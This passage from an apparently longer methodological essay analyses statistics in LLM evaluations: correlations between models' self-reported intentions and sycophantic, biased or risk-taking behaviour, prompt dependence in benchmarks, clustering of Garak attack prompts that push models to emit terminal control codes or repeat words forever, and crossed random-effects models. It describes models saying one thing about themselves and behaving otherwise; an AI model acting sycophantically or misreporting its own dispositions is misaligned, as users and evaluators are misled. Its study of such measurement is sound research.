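The way they score behaviour suggests a simpler explanation. They measure how well behaviour matches the policy in the questionnaire, so behaviour that raises the score under one policy lowers it under the opposite policy. Suppose a model's associations fit the stereotype 90 per cent of the way, whatever the questionnaire asks. Its match with "categorise without bias" is then 0.1, and its match with "use quick intuition" is 0.9. If it rates its intention at 6.5 out of 7 for the first policy and 4 for the second, high ratings go with low matches, and the correlation across its 54 data points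 is close to −1, even though the ratings have not made the model more biased.

The same arithmetic produces a between-model slope near zero. The average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, and a model with a bias of 0.6 also averages 0.5. If every model has about the same average, there is almost no variation between models for the questionnaire averages to predict.

The published results fit this account. In separate conversations no policy can influence behaviour, and the between-model slopes for risk-taking, sycophancy and implicit bias are all 0.00 to two decimal places, under both settings and personas. For honesty, whose two policies are not opposites, they are −0.07 and −0.09. In the same conversation, the interval for the implicit bias slope of −0.03 runs from −0.07 to +0.01, far narrower than 11 models could give if their averages varied freely. The contrast between −0.63 and −0.03 is therefore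 probably little evidence of whether models that report less biased intentions are less biased.

The remaining evidence still shows that most of the models rated unbiased categorisation above quick intuition and then gave stereotyped associations. This gap between self-description and behaviour is like the one Jung and colleagues found with their questionnaires. It gives no reason to think that strengthening a model's stated intention would increase its bias.

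### Splitting the data by policy

The two policies also affect the other within-model correlations. Kocielnik and colleagues plotted every condition after subtracting each model's averages. For sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the points form two clusters, one for each policy, and the correlation comes from the difference between the clusters. Only the card game shows a gradual trend within each policy.

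A step like this can produce a very high correlation by itself. Suppose a model rates judging independently at about 6 and deferring at about 3, and its behaviour matches the first policy at about 1.0 and the second at about 0.4. Within each policy, the ratings and match scores vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. The policy then accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in both scores, and the correlation is 0.9 across all 54 conditions but zero among the 27 that share a policy. The 0.9 would therefore not help an evaluator predict which settings make the model more sycophantic.

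Subtracting each model's average doesn't help, because both policies are present in every model. A further split does. Let x̄_p be the model's average questionnaire score under one policy. The regression becomes

y = β_0 + β_W (x − x̄_p) + β_P (x̄_p − x̄) + β_B x̄ + error

Here β_P shows whether a model acts more in line with the policy it rates higher. β_W now compares only conditions that share a policy, so it shows whether a setting or persona that raises the rating also changes the behaviour.

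Kocielnik and colleagues ran a related check. For each model and setting, they subtracted the scores under one policy from those under the other, using the raw behaviour, and correlated the differences in intention with the differences in behaviour. For risk-taking, the correlation rose from +0.22 to +0.46. For sycophancy, it fell from +0.47 to −0.02. The change of policy shifted both intention ratings and sycophantic behaviour, but larger shifts in one did not go with larger shifts in the other. For implicit bias, the correlation changed from −0.59 to a weak +0.16, which is further evidence that the negative figure came from the scoring. The researchers point out that the check doesn't work for honesty, because the two honesty policies have no common scale.

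This check pools 297 differences from 11 models. Subtraction removes each model's general level but not differences in how strongly models react to a change of policy. The +0.46 could therefore come partly from some models shifting both their ratings and their risk-taking more than others. Its interval, 0.36 to 0.54, is what 297 independent differences would give.

Averaging over opposed policies also changes the meaning of x̄. A model that rates one policy at 6 and its opposite at 3 has an average of 4.5, as does a model with the reverse preferences. Preferences between the policies largely cancel, so the average mostly reflects the model's tendency to give high ratings to whatever it is asked about, much like the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. The between-model slope of +0.39 for sycophancy may therefore mean that models which report pressure to follow any policy also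 tend to follow any policy. That is a kind of compliance, but it is different from giving way to a user's opinion.

The opposed policies also make the comparison with Big Five traits unfair, because Big Five items mention no policy and their scores could not benefit from the step. The traits had average correlations with behaviour of at most 0.07 on the three tasks other than implicit bias, and Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the more specific questionnaire predicts better. They accept the asymmetry because they see specificity as the advantage they are testing.

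The settings also had little reproducible effect on the trait scores. Across matched settings, a model's trait scores in the two set-ups correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, so nearly all the variation was noise. Personas made openness reproducible, and its correlation with risk-taking then rose from 0.06 to 0.21, about what psychologists find in people. The correlations for the other traits stayed near zero.

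### What 11 models can support

Kocielnik and colleagues report an overall within-model correlation of 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.22 to 0.28. They treat the models as fixed, so the interval applies only to the 11 models in the study. Treating each model as one data point, with average correlations from −0.53 to +0.75, gives an interval of about −0.06 to +0.50.

With only 11 models, a correlation between models has to exceed 0.60 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the study had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation only if it was about 0.76 or stronger. The models come from eight developers, with two each from Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, so the effective sample may be smaller. Kocielnik and colleagues call their between-model test underpowered, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest that self-reports are useful for choosing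 between models, which their data do little to support.

The between-model slope for sycophancy had a p-value of 0.007, but that p-value relies on clustered standard errors, which are even less dependable with 11 models than with Contreras's 25. It was also the only significant one of the eight between-model slopes that the researchers report for the main ratings in the same conversation. If all eight true slopes were zero and the tests were independent, at least one p-value this low would turn up about 5 per cent of the time. The similar slope under the 27 settings, +0.38, comes from the same 11 models, so it is not independent confirmation.

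Within-model correlations support a modest claim about other models if nearly all the models tested agree in sign. A sign test counts each model once, however many conditions it contributes. In the same conversation, the correlation between attitude and honesty was positive in ten of the 11 models. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in 85. The correlation between intention and sycophancy was positive in eight of the ten models with data, and the correlation between intention and risk-taking was positive in eight of 11. Neither count is significant.

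## Prompts that are not independent of each other

A correlation across one model's prompts has the same weakness as a correlation across related models. Serapio-García and colleagues simulated 1,250 respondents by combining 50 self-descriptions with 25 wordings, so each self-description appears in 25 prompts. If the scores of two prompts with the same self-description correlate at 0.5 on each questionnaire, the design effect for a correlation between questionnaires is 1 + 24 × 0.5² = 7, and the 1,250 prompts carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. Ready-made benchmarks have the same problem when they include several versions of one question or attack.

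### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language ran into a related problem. They would test a few dozen words on many people and draw conclusions about the language as a whole, but their statistical tests accounted for the sampling of people and not of words. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers treat a factor as fixed if their claim covers only the cases tested, and as random if those cases are a sample from a larger population. Clark objected that psychologists treated words as fixed and then made claims about all words.

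Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell an example that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One experimenter believes that people spell nouns better than verbs, and another believes the opposite. In fact there is no difference. Each picks a random set of nouns and a random set of verbs, recruits participants and finds a statistically significant result supporting their belief.

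Suppose the difficulty of words varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an experimenter uses 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The average difficulty of the two sets will typically differ by about 10 × √(2/20), or 3 points, by chance. With enough participants, the experimenter can measure this difference very precisely. The result is correct for those 40 words but is not evidence of a difference between nouns and verbs in general.

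Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one of the two sources of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. Clark's remedy was to combine two tests. F1 averages over words and tests the difference across participants, while F2 averages over participants and tests it across words. The combined statistic is

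min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

In a typical experiment, the 5 per cent threshold for F is about 4. An F1 of 6 and an F2 of 5 would both pass it, but the resulting min F′ of 2.7 would not. In his lecture slides, Schuurman (2011) gives an example in which F1 was significant, F2 was nearly so, and min F′ had a p-value of 0.195.

The correction isn't always necessary. According to Schuurman's slides, a later reply by Raaijmakers (1999), *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argues that F1 is enough when a researcher carefully matches the words across conditions or uses the same words in every condition. Most of the chance variation from word selection then cancels out. The same applies when evaluators compare two models on the same prompts, but not when they compare one model's scores on two different benchmarks.

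### GPT-4 and lists of mangoes

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4, which is several generations old, so its accuracy serves here only as an illustration. They generated random lists of the words mango and peach and asked GPT-4 how often mango appeared. They then made changes that would hardly matter to a person. One version replaced mango and peach with airedale and aspidistra, another made mango appear 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, and a third put the list before the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 500 new lists in each cell.

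| List length | Mango and peach, question first | Airedale and aspidistra | Mango 70% of the time | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

The usual margin of error for GPT-4's 48.2 per cent accuracy at length 20 is ±4.4 points. It accounts for the choice of lists but not for changes in the wording, the words or their frequencies. Across the four versions, accuracy at that length has a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the four were a random sample of all reasonable versions, the best estimate of GPT-4's accuracy would be 46 per cent, give or take 35 points, and running more lists would not narrow that range. The 35 is only a rough guide, because Ball and colleagues chose the versions by hand.

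The direction of the changes was also hard to predict. Making mango more common lowered accuracy on lists of up to 20 items but raised it on longer ones. On lists of 15 numbers, attaching a person's name to each number raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median from 52.8 to 89.6 per cent but lowered its accuracy at sorting from 94.8 to 36.0 per cent. GPT-3.5 and small versions of Mistral and Llama were also sensitive to the changes in the counting task. The prompts were short and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which might have reduced the differences.

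Ball and colleagues conclude that an accuracy figure applies only to the exact set-up that produced it, unless shown otherwise. That is too strict for some purposes. A company that always puts the list before the question can treat the wording as fixed and rely on the figure for it. But an evaluator who says that a model "is 48 per cent accurate at counting", or "is sycophantic in 20 per cent of cases", is making a claim about a population of wordings from a sample of one.

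### Correlated prompts and changes in rank

Ball and colleagues varied a single prompt. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues looked for dependence among the prompts of four existing benchmarks, three with right answers and one of news summaries. They took 1,000 to 1,200 prompts from each and put the results in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. Two prompts are similar if the same models succeed on both.

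To test whether the similarities could be due to chance, they shuffled the results within each column many times. This kept each model's average but broke any link between prompts. The real tables differed significantly from the shuffled ones on all four benchmarks.

This is weak evidence that benchmarks contain near-duplicates. Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty, which can look like dependence between prompts. Jo and colleagues found that such differences can also look like dependence between models. One of the similarity measures, the share of models that had the same result on two prompts, can't detect anything when averaged over all pairs. That average depends only on how many prompts each model got right, which shuffling doesn't change, so its p-values of 0.52 to 0.60 are uninformative.

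Ailem and colleagues then reweighted the prompts and ranked the models again. They clustered prompts with similar results, then either kept only the most typical prompt in each cluster or weighted prompts by their distance from it. In comparisons of up to 14 models, some models moved by as many as five places. Keeping one prompt per cluster also shrinks the benchmark, so some of this movement may be noise.

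They also drew 100,000 sets of random weights. On the three benchmarks with right answers, a model's accuracy varied by up to 10 percentage points, and on one of them, ANLI, the top two models changed places in about half of the draws. Random weights are in effect a version of the bootstrap, so they show how much the scores would vary with another sample of prompts. For a model that is 80 per cent accurate on 1,200 independent prompts, the standard deviation of the accuracy is about 1.2 points, and 100,000 draws should span about 10 points. The variation is therefore no larger than independent prompts would produce. The reversals on ANLI mean that the two models were practically tied, which an ordinary confidence interval for their difference would also have shown.

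The choice of weights depends on what population the prompts represent. Ailem and colleagues argue that no weighting is right for everyone because each application has its own mix of prompts. A bank and a school could reasonably rank the same models differently.

They also tested whether prompts with similar meanings, measured with embeddings of whole prompts, had similar results. The link was significant only for the summaries. On ANLI, similar prompts did not have similar results, but prompts with similar human notes on why a model had failed, such as "the model might not know math", did. Two prompts about different subjects can therefore be closely dependent if both need arithmetic, and an evaluator who removes prompts with similar wording will miss this dependence.

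### Clustering similar attacks

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025, accepted at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) treats similar prompts as one source of information. It uses attacks from Garak, a tool that scans models for security weaknesses. One set of 58 prompts is designed to make a model print control codes that can disrupt a terminal, and another contains 36 requests to repeat a word forever. Attackers often write such prompts by varying one that has worked before.

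Suppose a set has ten attack prompts, eight of them near-copies of each other, and all eight succeed against a model while the other two fail. The ordinary success rate is 80 per cent. If the eight near-copies count as one cluster and the other two as one each, the rate is 33 per cent. Both figures are correct, but only the second averages over kinds of attack.

The method has to decide how many clusters there are. For n prompts, each run m times, it works as follows.

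1. Draw a number of clusters S at random, from a distribution centred at about half the number of prompts.
2. Sort the prompts into S clusters by merging those with the most similar embeddings.
3. Assume that all prompts in cluster k have the same success rate p_k, so that the number of successes for each prompt follows a binomial distribution with m trials. Before any data, every value of p_k from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
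4. Draw each p_k from its distribution given the results, and average the S rates.
5. Weight the outcome by how well S clusters explain the results, and repeat 10,000 times.

The corrected score is the weighted average over all the repetitions. The weights come from the results, so the data determine how finely the prompts are divided.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested clustering on four sets of Garak attacks and two models of 2.8 billion parameters, running each prompt 25 times. Compared with treating all prompts alike, clustering reduced the average error in predicting the results of held-out prompts by 4 to 73 per cent. They estimate that the usual approach overcounts the independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

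For the control-code attacks, the correction also changed how the two models compared. The ordinary rates were 0.31 for Mamba and 0.21 for Pythia, which makes Mamba look clearly more vulnerable. With clusters, the rates were 0.26 and 0.24. With hand-labelled clusters, they were 0.20 and 0.23, and Mamba looked slightly safer.

The gains in prediction apply to new prompts of a kind already in the benchmark. Llewellyn and colleagues set aside a fifth of the prompts for testing and balanced the split so that the same hand-labelled clusters appeared on both sides. Predicting a reworded attack from its near-copies is much easier than predicting a new kind of attack, which they could have tested by holding out whole clusters.

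The corrected intervals have a similar limit. For Mamba and the control codes, the ordinary interval ran from 0.22 to 0.40 and the corrected one from 0.24 to 0.28. The corrected interval is narrower, even though the analysis found fewer independent prompts, because the method averages the success rates of these particular clusters and counts only the uncertainty in each rate, which is small with 25 runs per prompt. It ignores the uncertainty from which kinds of attack the benchmark happens to include. This repeats Clark's fallacy with clusters in place of words. If the 58 prompts amounted to ten independent kinds, and prompts of one kind all behaved alike, an interval for other kinds of attack would have to be about √(58/10), or 2.4, times as wide as the ordinary one.

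### The crossed model

A study that runs several models on the same prompts has two samples at once. The crossed random-effects model describes the score of model m on prompt p as

y_mp = μ + a_m + b_p + c_mp + e_mp

Here μ is the overall mean, and a_m is the model effect, which is positive for a model that scores high on everything. b_p is the prompt effect, which is positive for a prompt on which every model scores high. c_mp is the interaction, the effect specific to one model on one prompt, and e_mp is run-to-run noise. The variances of a_m, b_p and c_mp are σ²_m, σ²_p and σ²_mp.

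Now average the scores of M models on P prompts. Each model effect is shared by all P of that model's scores, so the average contains only M independent model effects, however many prompts there are. In the same way, it contains only P independent prompt effects. There are MP interactions. Leaving out run noise, the sampling variance of the average is

σ²_m/M + σ²_p/P + σ²_mp/(MP)

Run noise would add a fourth term, the only one that repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt can reduce. The table gives the variance when σ²_m, σ²_p and σ²_mp all equal 1.

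| Models | Prompts | Answers | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.020 |

Using 100 times as many prompts lowers the variance only from 0.111 to 0.100, because the ten models contribute 0.1 however many prompts are used. Doubling the number of models from 10 to 20 nearly halves the variance. An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers in the first row as independent would calculate a variance of 3/1,000 and so a standard error of 0.055. The correct standard error is 0.33, six times as large.

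The formula's terms depend on the claim. If the claim is about only these ten models on other prompts of the same kind, the models are fixed, so the first term drops out and the variance is 0.011. If the claim is about other models on exactly these 100 prompts, the second term drops out and the variance is 0.101. Desai and colleagues' narrow intervals for ΔAUC apply to the first kind of claim.

Clustered prompts increase the second term. If the 100 prompts form 20 clusters of five, and prompt effects in the same cluster correlate at 0.8, the design effect is 4.2 and the second term rises from 0.01 to 0.042. Models that come in families increase the first term in the same way. If the ten models form two families of five with the same correlation, the first term rises from 0.1 to 0.42, and adding prompts does not reduce it.

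The same model shows how many prompts a between-model correlation needs. Prompt effects, such as difficulty, cancel out of such a correlation. What remains is the model effect and the average of P interactions, and the share of variance due to the model effect is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/P)

With equal variances and 100 prompts, this share is 0.99. Using 10,000 prompts can add almost nothing. The correlation still has only ten data points and must exceed 0.63 to be significant. More prompts help only if the models are very similar. If σ²_m is 0.01 instead of 1, the share is 0.5 with 100 prompts and 0.99 with 10,000.

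In a within-model correlation, the model effect is constant and drops out, and the sample consists of prompts. The evaluator needs more independent prompts, and adding near-copies of existing ones won't help much.

### An audit with 27,512 prompts

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on existing safety benchmarks. Four of these use a judge model's verdict to class each reply as harmful (0), safe (1) or ambiguous (0.5). Many small models write replies so poor that they are neither harmful nor a clear refusal. On HarmBench, about 55 per cent of replies were ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues wanted to know what makes a reply ambiguous, because a score that mostly reflects whether a model can write a clear sentence measures capability rather than safety.

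Shaik and colleagues calculated the share of the 26 models that gave ambiguous replies to each prompt. Pooling the prompts from all four benchmarks, they correlated this share with properties of the prompts and replies. Ambiguity was higher when replies were longer and their wording less predictable, and lower when replies were coherent and close in meaning to the prompt. They describe these results as associations and don't claim to show causes or how ambiguity changes with model size.

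In a sample of 27,512 independent prompts, any correlation above about 0.012 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the size of a correlation matters much more than its p-value. The prompts are also unlikely to be independent, since AirBench alone has 5,694 prompts for 314 categories of risk.

The pooling over benchmarks mixes different kinds of measurement. The benchmarks contributed very unequal numbers of prompts.

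| Benchmark | Prompts | Share of all prompts | Average ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 77% | 0.29 |
| AirBench | 5,694 | 21% | 0.35 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.5% | 0.55 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | 0.4% | 0.06 (16 models) |

The pooled result mainly reflects SALAD-Bench, which differs from the other three benchmarks in how replies were scored and how long they could be. Its judge gives a probability that a reply is unsafe, which Shaik and colleagues turned into three classes using cut-offs chosen separately for each model. They also limited replies to 256 tokens on SALAD-Bench and 512 on the others. These differences may explain part of any pooled correlation between length and ambiguity. That part is probably modest, since SALAD-Bench and AirBench have similar average ambiguity, but the sign of the true relation could still differ between benchmarks.

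Shaik and colleagues' prediction tests suggest that the benchmarks differ. A classifier trained on AirBench to predict ambiguous labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 on HarmBench but only 0.57 on SALAD-Bench, and one trained on HarmBench reached 0.55 on SALAD-Bench. Guessing gives 0.5. So a single correlation for all the prompts may not describe any one of the benchmarks well.

Averaging over models mixes the models in a less obvious way. Let x_mp be the length of model m's reply to prompt p, and let y_mp be 1 if the reply is ambiguous and 0 if not. The covariance between the two prompt averages is

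cov(x̄_p, ȳ_p) = (1/M²) Σ_m Σ_m′ cov(x_mp, y_m′p)

For 26 models the sum has 676 terms, and only 26 pair the length of a model's reply with the label on that reply. The other 650 pair one model's length with another model's label. Suppose half the models write longer replies to difficult prompts but always get clear labels, while the other half write replies of constant length but get ambiguous labels on difficult prompts. Length and ambiguity are then unrelated within every model, but their prompt averages correlate perfectly because difficulty raises both. Robinson's state totals had the same problem, with states in place of prompts.

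The remedy is to return to the 715,312 single replies and centre them. Let x̄_mb be model m's average on benchmark b and x̄_b the average of all models on that benchmark. Each value then splits into three differences:

x_mbp − x̄ = (x̄_b − x̄) + (x̄_mb − x̄_b) + (x_mbp − x̄_mb)

Doing the same for y gives three separate correlations. The correlation of the x̄_b − x̄ terms compares benchmarks and is of little use, because it has only four data points. The x̄_mb − x̄_b terms show whether models that write longer replies than others on the same benchmark also get more ambiguous labels, and they give 26 data points per benchmark. The x_mbp − x̄_mb terms show whether a model gets more ambiguous labels on the prompts to which it writes longer replies. In the example of the two halves, this correlation is zero, as it should be. It is the within-model correlation from the earlier table of three models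 and three prompts, with benchmarks separated as well. An evaluator should report it for each benchmark, because otherwise SALAD-Bench would dominate it too.

Difficult prompts could still produce a correlation at this level by making a model's replies both longer and less clear. Subtracting each prompt's average over the models as well leaves

x_mbp − x̄_mb − x̄_bp + x̄_b

where x̄_bp is the average for prompt p. This is the interaction in the crossed model plus run noise. If replies that are long for both their model and their prompt still tend to be ambiguous, the explanation more likely lies in the reply itself or in how the judge reads it.

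Centring doesn't make the 715,312 replies independent. They still come from 26 models, and any interval meant to cover other models and prompts has to resample both. Shaik and colleagues report results with models as data points only when they correlate ambiguity and the average safety score with 13 design features. Models tuned to follow instructions had less ambiguous replies (−0.49, p = 0.011), while the correlation between ambiguity and model size was weak (−0.27, p = 0.183). The −0.49 would not be significant after correcting for all 26 tests.

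The classifiers generalise to new models and to new prompts when each is tested separately. In one test, Shaik and colleagues trained on 20 models and predicted the labels of the other six, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on AirBench and 0.83 on HarmBench. The six models answered the same prompts as the other 20, so the classifier could learn which prompts tend to produce ambiguous replies. In another test, they held out a fifth of the prompts but used the same 26 models, and got 0.77 and 0.79. Measuring how well the classifiers predict ambiguity for a new model on a new benchmark would require a test that holds out models and prompts together.
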